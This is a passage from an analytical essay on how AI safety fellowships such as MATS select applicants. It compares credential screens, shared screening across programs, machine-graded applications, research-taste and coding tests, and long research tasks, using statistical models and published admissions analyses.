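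After the launch, the link between this tailoring and callbacks (private conversations started by the employer) fell by about 52%. The link between callbacks and a worker's review-based reputation score rose by 22%. Tailoring no longer predicted job offers, while the link between reputation and offers didn't change significantly. Employers therefore seem to have relied more on reputation when deciding whom to talk to, but not when deciding whom to hire.

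The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. ChatGPT may have written some of the latter, but an applicant who still writes a careful letter by hand probably gets less credit for it. These figures compare two periods, with no similar market that lacked the tool as a control. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the tool may not have caused the whole fall.

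Galdin and Silbert used data on coding jobs from the same site to simulate a market in which written applications carry no information. Employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. This was partly because more able workers tend to charge more, so employers who couldn't identify them chose cheaper people. A fellowship pays everyone the same stipend, so that part of the effect wouldn't apply.

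Galdin and Silbert's estimates of the two kinds of evidence are more relevant. Before language models, the written signal had a correlation of 0.55 with ability. Workers' observable characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, a correlation of 0.17, which is close to the two-stage model's 0.2 for credentials. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from workers' bids and effort rather than measuring it directly, but their estimates suggest that the evidence left after writing loses its value may be a poor substitute.

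Credentials can still become more useful relative to full review. Suppose easily generated text lowers the validity of a full review from 0.5 to 0.3. Fellows chosen with the credential screen then average 0.65, compared with 0.42 for those from a random shortlist. Reading all 2,200 applications and ignoring credentials gives 0.61, so the screen now does better and takes only 27% as long. Reading every application beats the screen only if reviewers also consider credentials, which raises the average to 0.71.

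But the same change makes it harder for applicants without credentials to prove themselves. In the earlier example, with a reliability of 0.4, an applicant without the credential had to score 0.6 points higher than a credential holder who scored 1.5 to get the same estimate. At a reliability of 0.2, the difference is 1.6 points. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed, which suggests that employers coped in the first few months. But they warn that employers of first-time job seekers may have no work history to fall back on. Fellowship applicants often have no work history either.

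Some newcomers may benefit. The tool helped most when people had previously written generic letters, and the gain was about half as large for workers who had tailored their earlier letters one standard deviation more than average. A talented applicant who writes awkward English, or who doesn't know what reviewers like to see, can now send a clearer application. If reviewers were rewarding polish that had nothing to do with research ability, they haven't lost much now that they can't rely on it.

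Some credentials will also remain more informative than others. A language model can help with a paper or a code repository, so research output may become less informative, while degrees and olympiad medals are harder to fake. Programs could then give more weight to university names, which probably predict research performance less well than relevant research does. Now that text is easy to produce, programs have good reason to want evidence that is hard to fake, but they can also get it by watching people work. Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could do more exploratory short-term hiring for this reason. Fellowships already let employers see people work, but only those the programs admit.

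### When several programs use the same screen

Suppose the same 2,200 people apply to five programs, each with 200 hours for full reviews. If all five use the same credential score, they read the same 600 applications, and nobody reads the other 1,600. Together they spend 1,000 hours, although reading every application once would take only 733.

All five programs reject the same 58% of the best 120 applicants unread. If each program instead used a different, equally weak credential, and the credentials' errors were unrelated, all five would reject only about 7% of these applicants unread. Real credentials overlap, since someone from a famous university is also more likely to have a paper, so the figure for a varied set of screens would be between 7% and 58%.

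The five programs also compete for the people they all like. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, point out that when firms share one evaluation, applicants who get any offers tend to get many, though each can accept only one. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines the waste when several firms interview the same person, and finds that firms can do much better if they account for this overlap instead of just following the shared ranking. A small fellowship that expects larger ones to pursue every medalist might find better people by looking elsewhere.

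An applicant whose application is read may still not get a place. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, using a shared algorithm instead of separate ones changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. They add that rejection by one employer doesn't imply rejection by the next, because the next chooses from the people who are left. That is true when employers work down a full ranking. It is less reassuring for someone who failed a first screen, because a program that can fill its places from 600 reviewed applications has no reason to go back to the other 1,600.

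A shared method can make the admitted group worse even if it is more accurate than each program's own method. Suppose two programs each admit one person from three applicants worth 10, 5 and 0, and a ranking method either gets the order right or mistakenly puts the best applicant last. If each program uses its own method, and each method is independently right 60% of the time, the programs miss the best applicant only when both methods are wrong, which happens 16% of the time. The two people admitted are then worth 13.4 in total on average. If both programs use one method that is right 70% of the time, they miss the best applicant 30% of the time, and the average total falls to 12. The shared method would have to be right 84% of the time to match the two separate ones.

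Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that two firms can each sensibly prefer a more accurate shared algorithm even though both would do better if neither used it. In the two-firm example, this happens only when the shared method is right between about 82% and 84% of the time, and the loss is below 2%. Hedden and Raghavan also call the loss modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related model and concludes that the risk to overall welfare doesn't seem grave. These results assume that firms will use their own methods when that pays. Fellowships that all screen on universities out of habit may not have considered the alternatives.

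Separate methods also help less if their errors are similar. Hedden and Raghavan note that human evaluators share many biases, so five fellowships with separate staff may overlook the same people even without a common rule. They suggest combining several assessments into one shared score. This did best in their simulations, slightly ahead of separate assessments and further ahead of a single shared one. Programs could get some of this benefit by reading different applications and exchanging notes. Making several real assessments takes work that a shared credential screen avoids.

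A shared screen can be especially unfair if it affects some groups more than others. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that outcomes become more efficient as evaluators agree more, but that inequality can rise if they agree more about one group than another. Such inequality could arise if five programs all rejected applicants without the credential at the first step but reviewed credential holders separately. A credential holder who had bad luck with one reviewer would have four more chances, while a strong applicant without the credential would have none.

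MATS made a similar change within one program when it centralized its early steps in summer 2026. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts before that, one of which had partly centralized review. So partial centralization didn't visibly help or hurt. But the ratings are noisy enough that a small change could easily go unnoticed, and mentors can't rate applicants rejected in the early steps.

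### Learning nothing about the people rejected

Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to shared algorithms may be that they explore too little. Their example is a hiring site that shows a profile to a few recruiters and stops showing it when none are interested. The site keeps recommending people already known to be good and never collects the evidence that could correct its mistakes about the others.

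A fellowship that screens on credentials can correct a mistaken opinion of the people it admits, but not of those it rejects unread. If programs use different screens, one program can learn how the kind of applicant it rejects performs by looking at another program's fellows, but if they all use the same screen, no program has records of how those applicants perform.

A program would need records on about 100 fellows with the credential and 100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 standard deviations in research performance. If each cohort included 20 fellows without the credential, that would take five cohorts, or longer if mentors' ratings are noisy. The comparison could still mislead if the program held applicants without the credential to a higher standard, which is one reason to choose some applicants for review at random. Programs could get an answer sooner by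 pooling their data, if at least some of them admit people the others would screen out.

### Fellowships as credentials

A fellowship is also a credential for the next program or employer. In MATS's survey of 123 alumni, respondents most often attributed the program's effect on them to connections and a stronger résumé, rather than to learning skills directly. They chose to take part in the survey, so they may not be typical of alumni, and people may notice more easily that an introduction got them a job than that they gradually became better researchers.

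Older surveys suggest that fellows gain more than a credential. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 38% of fellows named mentorship as the most valuable part of the program. Fellows also said that publication record and funding were their biggest remaining obstacles to a career in AI safety, so they still felt short of credentials after selection and training. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 8% of alumni said the program had made their publication much better, and several described starting new organizations. One wrote that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS.

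These benefits raise the value of a place, as in the increase from 10 to 13 in Spence's model. As employers take more notice of fellowships, more people have a reason to try to look like good applicants, so the first screen becomes easier to game while its decisions become more important.

Early mistakes can also carry over into later decisions. Onuchic describes a model by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg in which each evaluator sees a person's work and reports from earlier evaluators, who may be biased. An employer who sees a fellowship on a CV is in a similar position. If a degree helped a candidate get into the fellowship, an employer who gives full credit for the fellowship and then extra credit for the degree counts the degree twice. Someone whom the program rejected for lacking the degree loses the fellowship and then the credit an employer would have given for it, even if the employer has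 no preference for famous universities.

In one respect, a fellowship is a much better credential than a degree, because a mentor has watched the fellow do research in the field for several months. A reference from that mentor could help a fellow from an unknown university more than one who already looks impressive. A part-time program such as SPAR could therefore give people without elite backgrounds a way into more competitive fellowships, as long as its mentors don't select for the same credentials.

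## Short tests and machine-graded applications

A fair alternative to a credential screen has to require about as little effort from the program. Short tests marked by software come close, as does having a language model grade what applicants have already written, because both take almost none of a reviewer's time. The main question is whether they predict research performance better than a few lines of a CV.

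### What a better first screen would gain

Suppose the program in the two-stage model replaces its credential score with a test. As before, 2,200 people apply, 600 get a full review and 120 get places.

| First screen | Mean quality of those admitted | Best 120: rejected unread | Best 120: admitted | Admitted, but below the applicants' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential, validity 0.2 | 0.93 | 58% | 27 | 18 |
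| Test, validity 0.3 | 1.02 | 50% | 30 | 14 |
| Test, validity 0.4 | 1.11 | 41% | 34 | 11 |
| None (all 2,200 reviewed) | 1.01 | 0% | 30 | 15 |

A test with a validity of 0.4 doubles the screen's contribution. Fellows chosen with this screen are better on average than those the program would find by reading every application without a test. Reading every application and also counting the test score would raise the average only a little, to 1.19. But even with this screen, the program rejects about 50 of the best 120 applicants without reading their applications.

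The validity of 0.4 is a target, and nobody has shown that any test given to AI safety applicants reaches it. In Sackett and colleagues' results, tests of job knowledge just reach it, but cognitive tests average only 0.31. A first screen also has to be short, which makes it less accurate. If 80% of the variation in scores on an hour-long test would repeat when people took a similar test, the standard formula for test length gives 57% for a 20-minute version. A validity of 0.31 would then fall to about 0.26. The shorter test would still predict better than a credential with a validity of 0.2, but not better than one with a validity of 0.3.

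The program can also use both. If their errors are independent and the program weights each optimally, a test with a validity of 0.36 and a credential with a validity of 0.2 together predict as well as a single test with a validity of 0.4.

### How MATS graded applications in summer 2026

In a College Board survey of American colleges, fewer than 5% reported using AI to review written application materials. MATS, by contrast, used AI for most of its early cuts in summer 2026. The unsigned analysis of its admissions, summarized in MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, describes how.

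At Stage 1, the model rejected applicants below the minimum bar. It also gave each applicant a label for individual streams, from "strong advance" to "strong reject". The streams could see these labels later but made their own decisions.

At Stage 2, MATS combined the model's rubric grades for the empirical track into the composite, which ran from 0 to 4. It had three parts:

- **Research skills (50%).** MATS multiplied this score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and by 0.6 if it was distant.
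- **Technical execution (35%).** Half of this came from machine learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics.
- **Soft skills (15%).**

Someone who scores 3 on everything gets a composite of 3.0 with directly relevant experience and 2.4 with distant experience. That 0.6 gap is as large as the gap between the best and worst possible scores for soft skills.

MATS chose the weights in its composite score by judgment. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* compares them with two alternatives by how well each predicts whether a stream will rank an applicant. The official weights give an AUC of 0.674, and equal weights give 0.675. Weights fitted to the data give 0.71, but this was measured on the same applicants used to fit them. The exact weights therefore hardly matter for predicting which applicants streams will want. Machine learning engineering makes up 17.5%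 of the official composite but has zero weight in the fitted version.

### Whether the grades matched the streams' choices

The composite score predicted whether an applicant appeared on a stream's ranking with an AUC of 0.82 across all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, according to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*. Among the 791 people listed as applying to streams, the AUC was 0.68.

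The first figure is higher mainly because MATS used the composite to decide who reached the streams. Streams never assessed the people MATS rejected, so they couldn't be ranked however good they were, yet the analysis counts each of them as a correct prediction. Even an irrelevant criterion would have seemed to predict rankings if MATS had used it to reject people.

Splitting applicants into fifths by composite score shows how much of the result comes from this gate. The counts here come from MATS's published percentages:

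| Composite score | Applicants | Applied to streams | Ranked by a stream | Ranked, as a share of those who applied to streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second fifth | 337 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Middle fifth | 337 | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 335 | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 338 | 337 | 97 | 29% |

MATS says the bottom three-fifths "essentially never reach Stage 3", but 260 of the 791 people came from that group. Some probably got through on another track, and MATS let others in by special routes. If streams had ranked the rejected applicants at the same rates as people with similar scores who got through, about 80 more would have appeared on rankings, and the AUC for the whole pool would have been roughly 0.7. This assumption is generous to the rejected applicants, because those who got through with low scores often had something else in their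 favor. Still, the estimate suggests that the composite is only a moderately good guide to streams' opinions.

Even the 0.68 may be slightly too high. MATS's stage counts show only 638 people from this track reaching Stage 3, so the 791 may include some whom no stream reviewed.

A larger problem is that an applicant can appear on a ranking without going on to do good research. An AUC of 0.68, with 19% of people ranked, implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the composite and the streams' opinions. In the two-stage model, a screen with a validity of 0.4 and a review with a validity of 0.5 have a correlation of only 0.2 if their errors are independent. To reach 0.35 with independent errors, the composite would need a validity of 0.7, far above anything in Sackett and colleagues' results. More likely, some of the same CV features raised both the model's scores and the mentors' opinions,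 whether or not those features predict good research. The agreement between the composite and the mentors therefore can't show that the composite meets the 0.4 target.

MATS had one outside check on its composite, a long engineering task that it didn't design. Megastream, a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run, sends the task to some applicants. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and task results for 87 people (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.26). They had already passed several selection steps, so range restriction probably hid some of the relationship. The result doesn't establish whether the composite is useful, and it concerns only engineering, which is one part of research.

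There is also little to learn from the model's Stage 1 advice. According to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, the model had recommended advancing the applicant in 97.7% of the cases where a stream later ranked them. But it recommended advancing in 91% of all cases, so it was unlikely to miss many. Streams ranked 3.0% of the people it recommended to them, compared with 2.8% of everyone who applied. The strength of the recommendation was more informative, since streams ranked 5.9% of the "strong advance" cases and 2.1% of the "lean advance" ones, but this difference may partly reflect streams following the labels they saw.

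MATS also advanced some applicants on grounds other than their composite score. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 whom MATS advanced because their coding test scores were in the top 10%. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced normally. MATS concludes that this route added clear value, but the comparison is unfair. The composites of those advanced for coding averaged 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone who applied to streams, while the other group's averaged 0.06, which looks more like missing data than weak applications.

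The other exception involves trainees of Neel Nanda, a mentor with his own selection process. Of his 23 trainees in the applicant pool, nine passed Stage 2 and 14 failed it. Streams ranked five of the nine (56%) and eight of the 14 (57%). These numbers are very small, and most of the rankings in the second group probably came from Nanda himself. But once a mentor had seen these trainees work, the machine grading of their applications seemed to add nothing.

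### The research-taste test

Many empirical streams asked applicants to take a test of research taste, meaning judgment about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Applicants read a fictional research scenario and evaluated a direction for the work. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a later version, in which the applicant had to suggest hypotheses and prioritize follow-ups. It took about an hour and a half.

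MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took the test in summer 2026. Its AUC for being ranked was 0.63, about the same as the composite's 0.62 in the same group. The grades also lined up with streams' choices:

| Grade on the test | People | Mean score | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53 | 28% |
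| Near expectations | 91 | 46 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 35 | 12% |
| Cheated (misused AI tools) | 24 | 64 | 12% |

The test and the composite predicted the same outcome about equally well, and their correlation was only 0.03, so using them together should improve prediction. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the test to the composite raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, though the interval for the gain just includes zero.

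As with the coding test, the people choosing fellows presumably looked at the scores, so the AUC partly measures how much they trusted the test. When MATS published the analysis, mentors hadn't yet rated the summer 2026 fellows. The test is worth trying as a first screen because its task resembles research and it adds to what a CV shows, but there is no evidence yet about its validity.

MATS also tried a test that took far fewer resources. As MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains, applicants ranked a list of AI risks and were scored on how closely they matched a reference order. Adding this score improved the composite's AUC by about 0.03, again with an interval that includes zero. But the test is a worse measure of research ability than its AUC suggests, because anyone who learns the preferred order can copy it, and a thoughtful applicant who disagrees with MATS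 about the risks will lose points.

### When a rubric is a credential screen

A rubric can reward much the same things as credentials. When the main evidence is a CV, points for research skills go largely to people with publications and research jobs, which often came through a good university or a supervisor with contacts. The relevance multiplier also takes up to 40% off the research score of someone who did excellent work in another field. MATS welcomes technical researchers without machine learning experience in its call for winter 2027, but its composite score in summer 2026 made it harder for them to get through.

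Language models may add a bias toward prestigious credentials. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) had four fairly small models score fictional candidates who differed only in the details under test. Candidates from MIT scored 0.30 points higher out of 10 than those from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. Changing the name from English to Spanish or Arabic made no clear difference. In a separate experiment, a paper in *Nature* rather than in a little-known journal raised scores by 1.94 points, compared with 0.34 for the university.

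Some preference for *Nature* is reasonable, because its papers have passed a much tougher selection. Leyva-Vázquez edits the little-known journal, and larger models may behave differently. But hiding universities while leaving journal names visible would remove only the smaller of the two advantages.

A 0.3-point bonus can noticeably change who is selected because many applicants score close to the cut-off. Suppose the bonus equals 0.3 standard deviations of the applicants' scores, only one of two equally good groups receives it, and a program keeps the top 27% of applicants. The program will keep about 32% of the favored group and 23% of the other.

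Applicants' names may also affect a model's grades, despite the null result above. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found, in trials it describes as contrived, that every model tested favored names associated with women, older people and white people. A program can prevent any such effect by deleting names from applications before the model sees them.

It can do the same with universities, employers and journals, then add a credential back afterwards as a separate score with a fixed weight. This is better than letting the model give the credential an unknown weight. A program can also measure how much credentials affect its grader's scores. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of language models as peer reviewers, attributed the same manuscripts to authors from Harvard or from Bridgewater State, a much less prestigious university. A fellowship could cheaply run a similar test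 by putting a few hundred old applications through its grader twice, changing only the university.

Blinding only partly solves the problem, because a CV without names still lists papers and jobs. To avoid relying on credentials, the program has to grade something that every applicant had a chance to produce, such as answers to the same questions. The best evidence that a machine can grade these answers well comes from a randomized experiment at a Ghanaian nonprofit that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools.

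In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) had both people and GPT-4 use a rubric to grade six written answers from each of 697 applicants. They then chose at random whether the human or GPT-4 grades would count for each applicant. Applicants who passed went to a full day of exercises and interviews, where the assessors didn't know which grading method had let them through.

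When people graded alone, 59% of applicants passed and 21% eventually got an offer. When GPT-4's grades counted, 92% passed and 39% got an offer. Much of the difference came from GPT-4's more lenient grading, which screened out few applicants. But the applicants invited on GPT-4's grades were also more likely to get an offer (42% compared with 35%). Among roughly the top 50 applicants in each group, 49% of those graded by GPT-4 got offers, compared with 32% of those graded by people. GPT-4 was also more consistent, repeating its own grade for the same answer about 80% of the time, while two human graders agreed 44% of the time.

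Showing GPT-4's grades to human graders achieved much less. When graders had disagreed with GPT-4, their final grade still differed from its grade about 81% of the time. The extra step made grading 13–17% slower and didn't clearly improve the results.

The outcome here was a one-day assessment, not success in the job, and teachers need different skills from alignment researchers. Still, the result contrasts with MATS's earlier cohorts, in which machine counts of skills on CVs predicted mentors' ratings much less well than human reviewers' scores did. One plausible reason is that GPT-4 graded answers to specific questions using explicit criteria, whereas the MATS counts depended on what applicants put on their CVs.

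### When applicants use AI too

Detection software flagged at least one answer from about 60% of the Ghanaian applicants as written by a language model. GPT-4 and human graders both scored such answers higher, GPT-4 by a larger margin. This is awkward for a machine-graded screen, because a program can end up using one model to grade another model's work.

MATS ran applicants' writing through the detector that Awuah and colleagues used. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that the detector flagged at least one answer from 37% of the 2,104 people covered. One question asked how applicants' work would reduce risk. Streams ranked 5.1% of people whose answer to that question was flagged, compared with 9.7% of people whose answer was classified as human. Streams may have penalized AI use, or people with less to say may rely on AI more.

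Awuah and colleagues found no false positives among essays written before ChatGPT. But that check doesn't cover the applicants MATS worries about, who write an answer in their second language and ask a model to correct it. Rejecting them because a detector flagged their answers would be unfair.

Models may also favor their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that most models preferred résumés they had written to human-written versions of the same content. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the résumé, or taking a vote that included smaller models, reduced this preference by 17–63%. At MATS, applicants with more AI-written text had slightly lower composite scores, so any such preference wasn't strong enough to put them ahead.

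Cheating on a test does more damage. On the research-taste test, the 24 people whom MATS caught misusing AI averaged the same score as those who exceeded expectations. A mentor can disregard a suspicious score, as streams mostly did, but an automatic cut-off would pass nearly all of these people.

The two-stage model shows how quickly cheating weakens a screen. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.4 for people who take it honestly, everyone who cheats passes, and cheaters are as good as the average applicant. If 6% of applicants cheat, the share that MATS caught, they take up 132 of the 600 reviews, and the test works only as well as one with a validity of 0.34 and no cheating. It is no better than the credential screen if about one in six cheat, and worse if one in five do.

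Programs could instead let everyone use AI. This would remove the advantage from cheating, but it would require a task that people can still do better than a model. Tristan Hume, who leads work on making code run faster at Anthropic, describes how hard it has been to design such a task there in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. More than 1,000 people have completed his take-home test, in which candidates may use AI to speed up code running on a simulated chip.

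Claude Opus 4 produced a better solution than almost all applicants within the four-hour limit. Hume then changed the problem to start where the model had struggled, and cut the limit to two hours because scheduling four had caused delays. That version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result in two hours. He tried a different problem based on difficult work of his own, and the model solved that too. The third version uses puzzles in a small, unusual programming language, which Opus 4.5 handled badly, though newer models may already do better.

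Hume regrets that the new test no longer resembles the job. This matters for fellowships because they test applicants partly on the assumption that the test resembles research. A program that keeps changing its test so that AI models can't solve it may end up measuring skill at odd puzzles, and it can no longer compare scores between cohorts.

The other option is supervision. A fellowship can watch applicants take a short test over video, or ask them to explain a few of their answers in a ten-minute call. Doing this for 2,200 people would take too many hours, but calling only the 600 who pass would take 100. A program with a 200-hour budget could call a random sixth of those 600 in about 17 hours, and warn everyone beforehand that they might be called.

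### Practice and access

Tests also reward people who know what to expect, including those who have read other applicants' advice. On his blog, the applicant yeedrag advises others to practice writing code that is easy to reorganize before taking MATS's coding test. For another program's test, he recommends one of three problems because the others are harder.

He also reports that the average MATS applicant scored about 540 out of 600 and that most people with full marks were rejected. If that's right, the test was too easy to distinguish between the strongest coders, and a careless mistake could have lowered someone's score more than a real difference in ability would.

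A program can reduce the effect of practice by publishing sample questions and rotating the real ones. MATS says applicants don't need special preparation for the winter 2027 reasoning test, which covers numbers, probability and spatial problems. MATS said the standardized assessments in the previous round measured the skills "most predictive of success", but it hasn't published figures on how well these newer tests predict fellows' performance.

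Time is also a barrier. The applicant who described the autumn 2026 process had about a week to complete two 90-minute tests and 14 essay questions while doing a software internship. He scored 435 out of 600 on the coding assessment, apparently near the bottom, but still got a place, which he credits mainly to an essay. With a strict cut-off on that test, he probably would not have got in.

Tests give a chance to people whom a CV screen might reject. Hume says his take-home test was especially valuable for candidates with little experience on paper, and that several of his team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees. He gives no figures, and nobody knows how the people who failed would have done in the job. But a credential screen would probably have rejected some of those recent graduates before they had shown any code.

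### What each filter costs

These estimates assume that staff time costs $50 an hour and that grading an application costs about 8 cents, based on a model reading 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) at $5 per million and writing 1,000 at $25 per million. They exclude design costs and license fees for commercial tests.

| Filter | Reviewer minutes per applicant | Extra applicant minutes | Cost to the program per applicant | Applicants' time if all 2,200 take part |
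|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at credentials | 0.5 | 0 | $0.40 | 0 hours |
| Machine grade of the existing application | 0 | 0 | $0.08 | 0 hours |
| The same, with a person fully reviewing one in ten | 2 | 0 | $1.75 | 0 hours |
| 20-minute reasoning test, marked by software | 0 | 20 | Close to zero | 733 hours |
| 90-minute research-taste test, marked by a model | 0 | 90 | $0.08 | 3,300 hours |
| The same, marked by a person in 5 minutes | 5 | 90 | $4.20 | 3,300 hours |
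| Two-hour coding test, marked by software | 0 | 120 | Close to zero | 4,400 hours |
| Full review | 20 | 0 | $17 | 0 hours |

Designing a test adds little to the cost per applicant. Hume spent two weeks on his first version. At $50 an hour, that is about $4,000, or $1.80 for each of 2,200 applicants. His time surely costs Anthropic more, and a program may have to pay for a redesign whenever a new model can solve the test.

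Most of the burden of testing falls on applicants. Giving everyone a 20-minute test takes 733 hours of their time, as long as reviewers would need to read every application in full, and about 94% of those applicants won't get a place. That may be acceptable for a 20-minute test, particularly if the alternative is rejection for lacking a credential. A 90-minute test is much harder to justify, so a program should give longer tests only to people who have passed a shorter one. If 600 people take the research-taste test instead of 2,200, total applicant time on it falls from 3,300 hours to 900.

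Programs can also share scores. Constellation's Astra fellowship accepts applicants' existing MATS coding test results, which saves two hours for anyone who applies to both. But if both programs rejected people below the same score, someone who did badly on the test once would be rejected by both.

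## Research tasks, references and limits on applying

A program can also save review time by asking more of applicants, or of people who know their work. Neel Nanda leads research at Google DeepMind on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Applicants to his MATS stream spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice and send him a write-up. They can spend another two hours writing a summary.

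### Nanda's research task

About 32 applicants go on to a paid five-week online phase. They spend three weeks part-time on learning and small projects, then two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda picks about eight to stay for a 12-week in-person program, based mainly on how they did in the sprint. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, gives the same numbers for the following round.

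Nanda says he uses such a long task because he wants the most promising people, who may not look the best on paper. He tries to judge potential as well as past work, but admits the result is still very noisy. According to an older page about his stream, MATS's *AI Interpretability*, he also tries to allow for how much applicants already know about the field.

Nanda lists the backgrounds of 33 fellows from four cohorts. Twelve were doctoral students, recent PhD graduates or postdocs, and seven were undergraduates. The others were five former software engineers, three master's students, three independent researchers, two quantitative traders and an entrepreneur. In one cohort, five of the eight fellows had almost no interpretability experience. The backgrounds vary widely, but Nanda doesn't say which universities the fellows attended, so some of the undergraduates may have had very impressive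 CVs.

According to Nanda, the typical fellow publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a top machine learning conference. But he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, so this success could be due as much to his supervision as to his selection. The people he turned down after the sprint are better evidence of how noisy his selection is. In one cohort, he turned down roughly 24 people. Five of them found other MATS mentors, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects, so quite a few could evidently do useful research.

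The sprint should improve the final choice considerably. Suppose 500 people apply, the 12-hour task has a validity of 0.5 and the sprint has a validity of 0.6. If Nanda chose eight people from the write-ups alone, they would average 1.25 standard deviations above the average applicant. If he chose 32 from the write-ups and then eight of those after the sprint, the eight would average about 1.6. These validities are guesses. The work samples in Sackett and colleagues' review had an average validity of only 0.33, but they were rarely as long or as close to the real job.

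### Who pays for the reviewer's time

If 500 people each spend 12 hours applying for eight places, they spend 6,000 hours in total. A reader who spends five minutes on each summary and 20 minutes on each of the best 100 write-ups needs about 75 hours, so applicants spend about 80 hours for every hour of review.

Other programs ask for less. Pivotal Research shortened its form after concluding that application time was a meaningful burden. The main form should now take most people under an hour, and each mentor's questions should take 15 to 30 minutes. The estimates below use an hour and a half for each Pivotal applicant. For MATS, they use three hours for everyone's general application and another six and a half for people who reach the streams. That second figure is half the time the applicant yeedrag spent on stream questions.

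| Process | Applicants' total hours | Places | Applicants' hours per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal, 830 applicants | 1,245 | 25 | 50 |
| MATS, 2,200 applicants, of whom 800 reach streams | 11,800 | 126 | 94 |
| Nanda's stream, 500 applicants | 6,000 | 8 | 750 |

Nanda's figure falls to 188 hours per place if the 32 paid places in the online phase are included. At $20 an hour, his applicants' time is worth $120,000, or $15,000 for each final place. The $15,000 is about a third of the $43,200 in stipend and computing that MATS offers a fellow, and none of it appears in the program's budget. A comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* suggests that applicants for a single position might together spend thousands of hours applying.

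Nanda designed the task to be worth doing whatever the outcome, and says some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it so much they decided to pursue research. People who felt they had wasted a weekend may have been less likely to tell him. But someone who wants to know whether they like interpretability will learn far more from doing it for 12 hours than from writing an essay about their motivation.

### Motivation and free time

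A long task discourages people who aren't very interested. Nanda's criteria on the older MATS page include enthusiasm and curiosity, but he gives them little weight because they are easy to fake in an application. They are harder to fake when applicants have to work on a problem for 12 hours.

The research task also discourages people who are short of time. Suppose a final place is worth $20,000 to an applicant with the average 1.6% chance of getting one, which makes applying worth $320. If the task takes 12 hours, someone who values their time at $20 an hour gives up $240 and should apply. Someone equally keen who has young children or a second job, and values an hour at $40, gives up $480 and shouldn't. People with no interest in interpretability don't apply either, so Nanda can't tell how many of each group he has lost.

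Suppose 150 of the 500 potential applicants didn't apply because they couldn't spare the time, and they were as good on average as the rest. The 32 people chosen for the online phase would average 0.90 instead of 0.98, a loss the program would hardly notice. Almost all of the harm would fall on those 150 people.

The same problem affects programs that reward sacrifices people made before applying. Jacob helps organize the Lateral Workshop, a three-day program for professionals moving into AI safety. In explaining how his team chose from over 700 applications, he encouraged applicants to mention sacrifices that show commitment, such as organizing a Saturday reading group or taking time off work to study. A reading group takes a few hours, but unpaid leave requires savings, so a reviewer who gives equal credit for both is fairer to applicants without savings.

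### Shorter, paid and reusable tasks

Splitting the task into stages saves most of the applicants' time. If all 500 people first do two hours of work and only the best 150 do the other ten, the total falls from 6,000 hours to 2,500. Assuming each hour gives equally good evidence, the two-hour part has a validity of only 0.23, but the 32 people chosen after both parts still average about 0.90, compared with 0.98 if everyone does the full task.

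That is the same average as when the long task deters 150 applicants. A program therefore loses nothing by splitting the task if those people apply because the first part is shorter and then find time for the second. They would have more reason to find the time, because applicants who reach the second part have a 21% chance of a paid place, compared with 6% at the start.

Payment would help them further. Paying all 500 applicants $25 an hour for the full task would cost $150,000 and might attract people who mainly want the money. Paying only the 150 who reach the second part would cost $37,500, less than the stipend and computing for one fellow.

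Applicants can also reuse work. Nanda accepts interpretability research that applicants have already done, but holds it to a higher standard, which is reasonable because they may have had months to do it. MATS lets people who applied earlier in 2026 fill in parts of the winter 2027 form from their previous application. Programs could also agree on a common research task. An applicant to three programs would then spend 12 hours instead of 36, and each program could still judge the work for itself.

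Nanda encourages applicants to use AI tools, since researchers use them too, but warns that he will reject write-ups that read like careless AI output. His task, like any test that allows AI, will work only while people add something to what a model can do alone.

### What references can show

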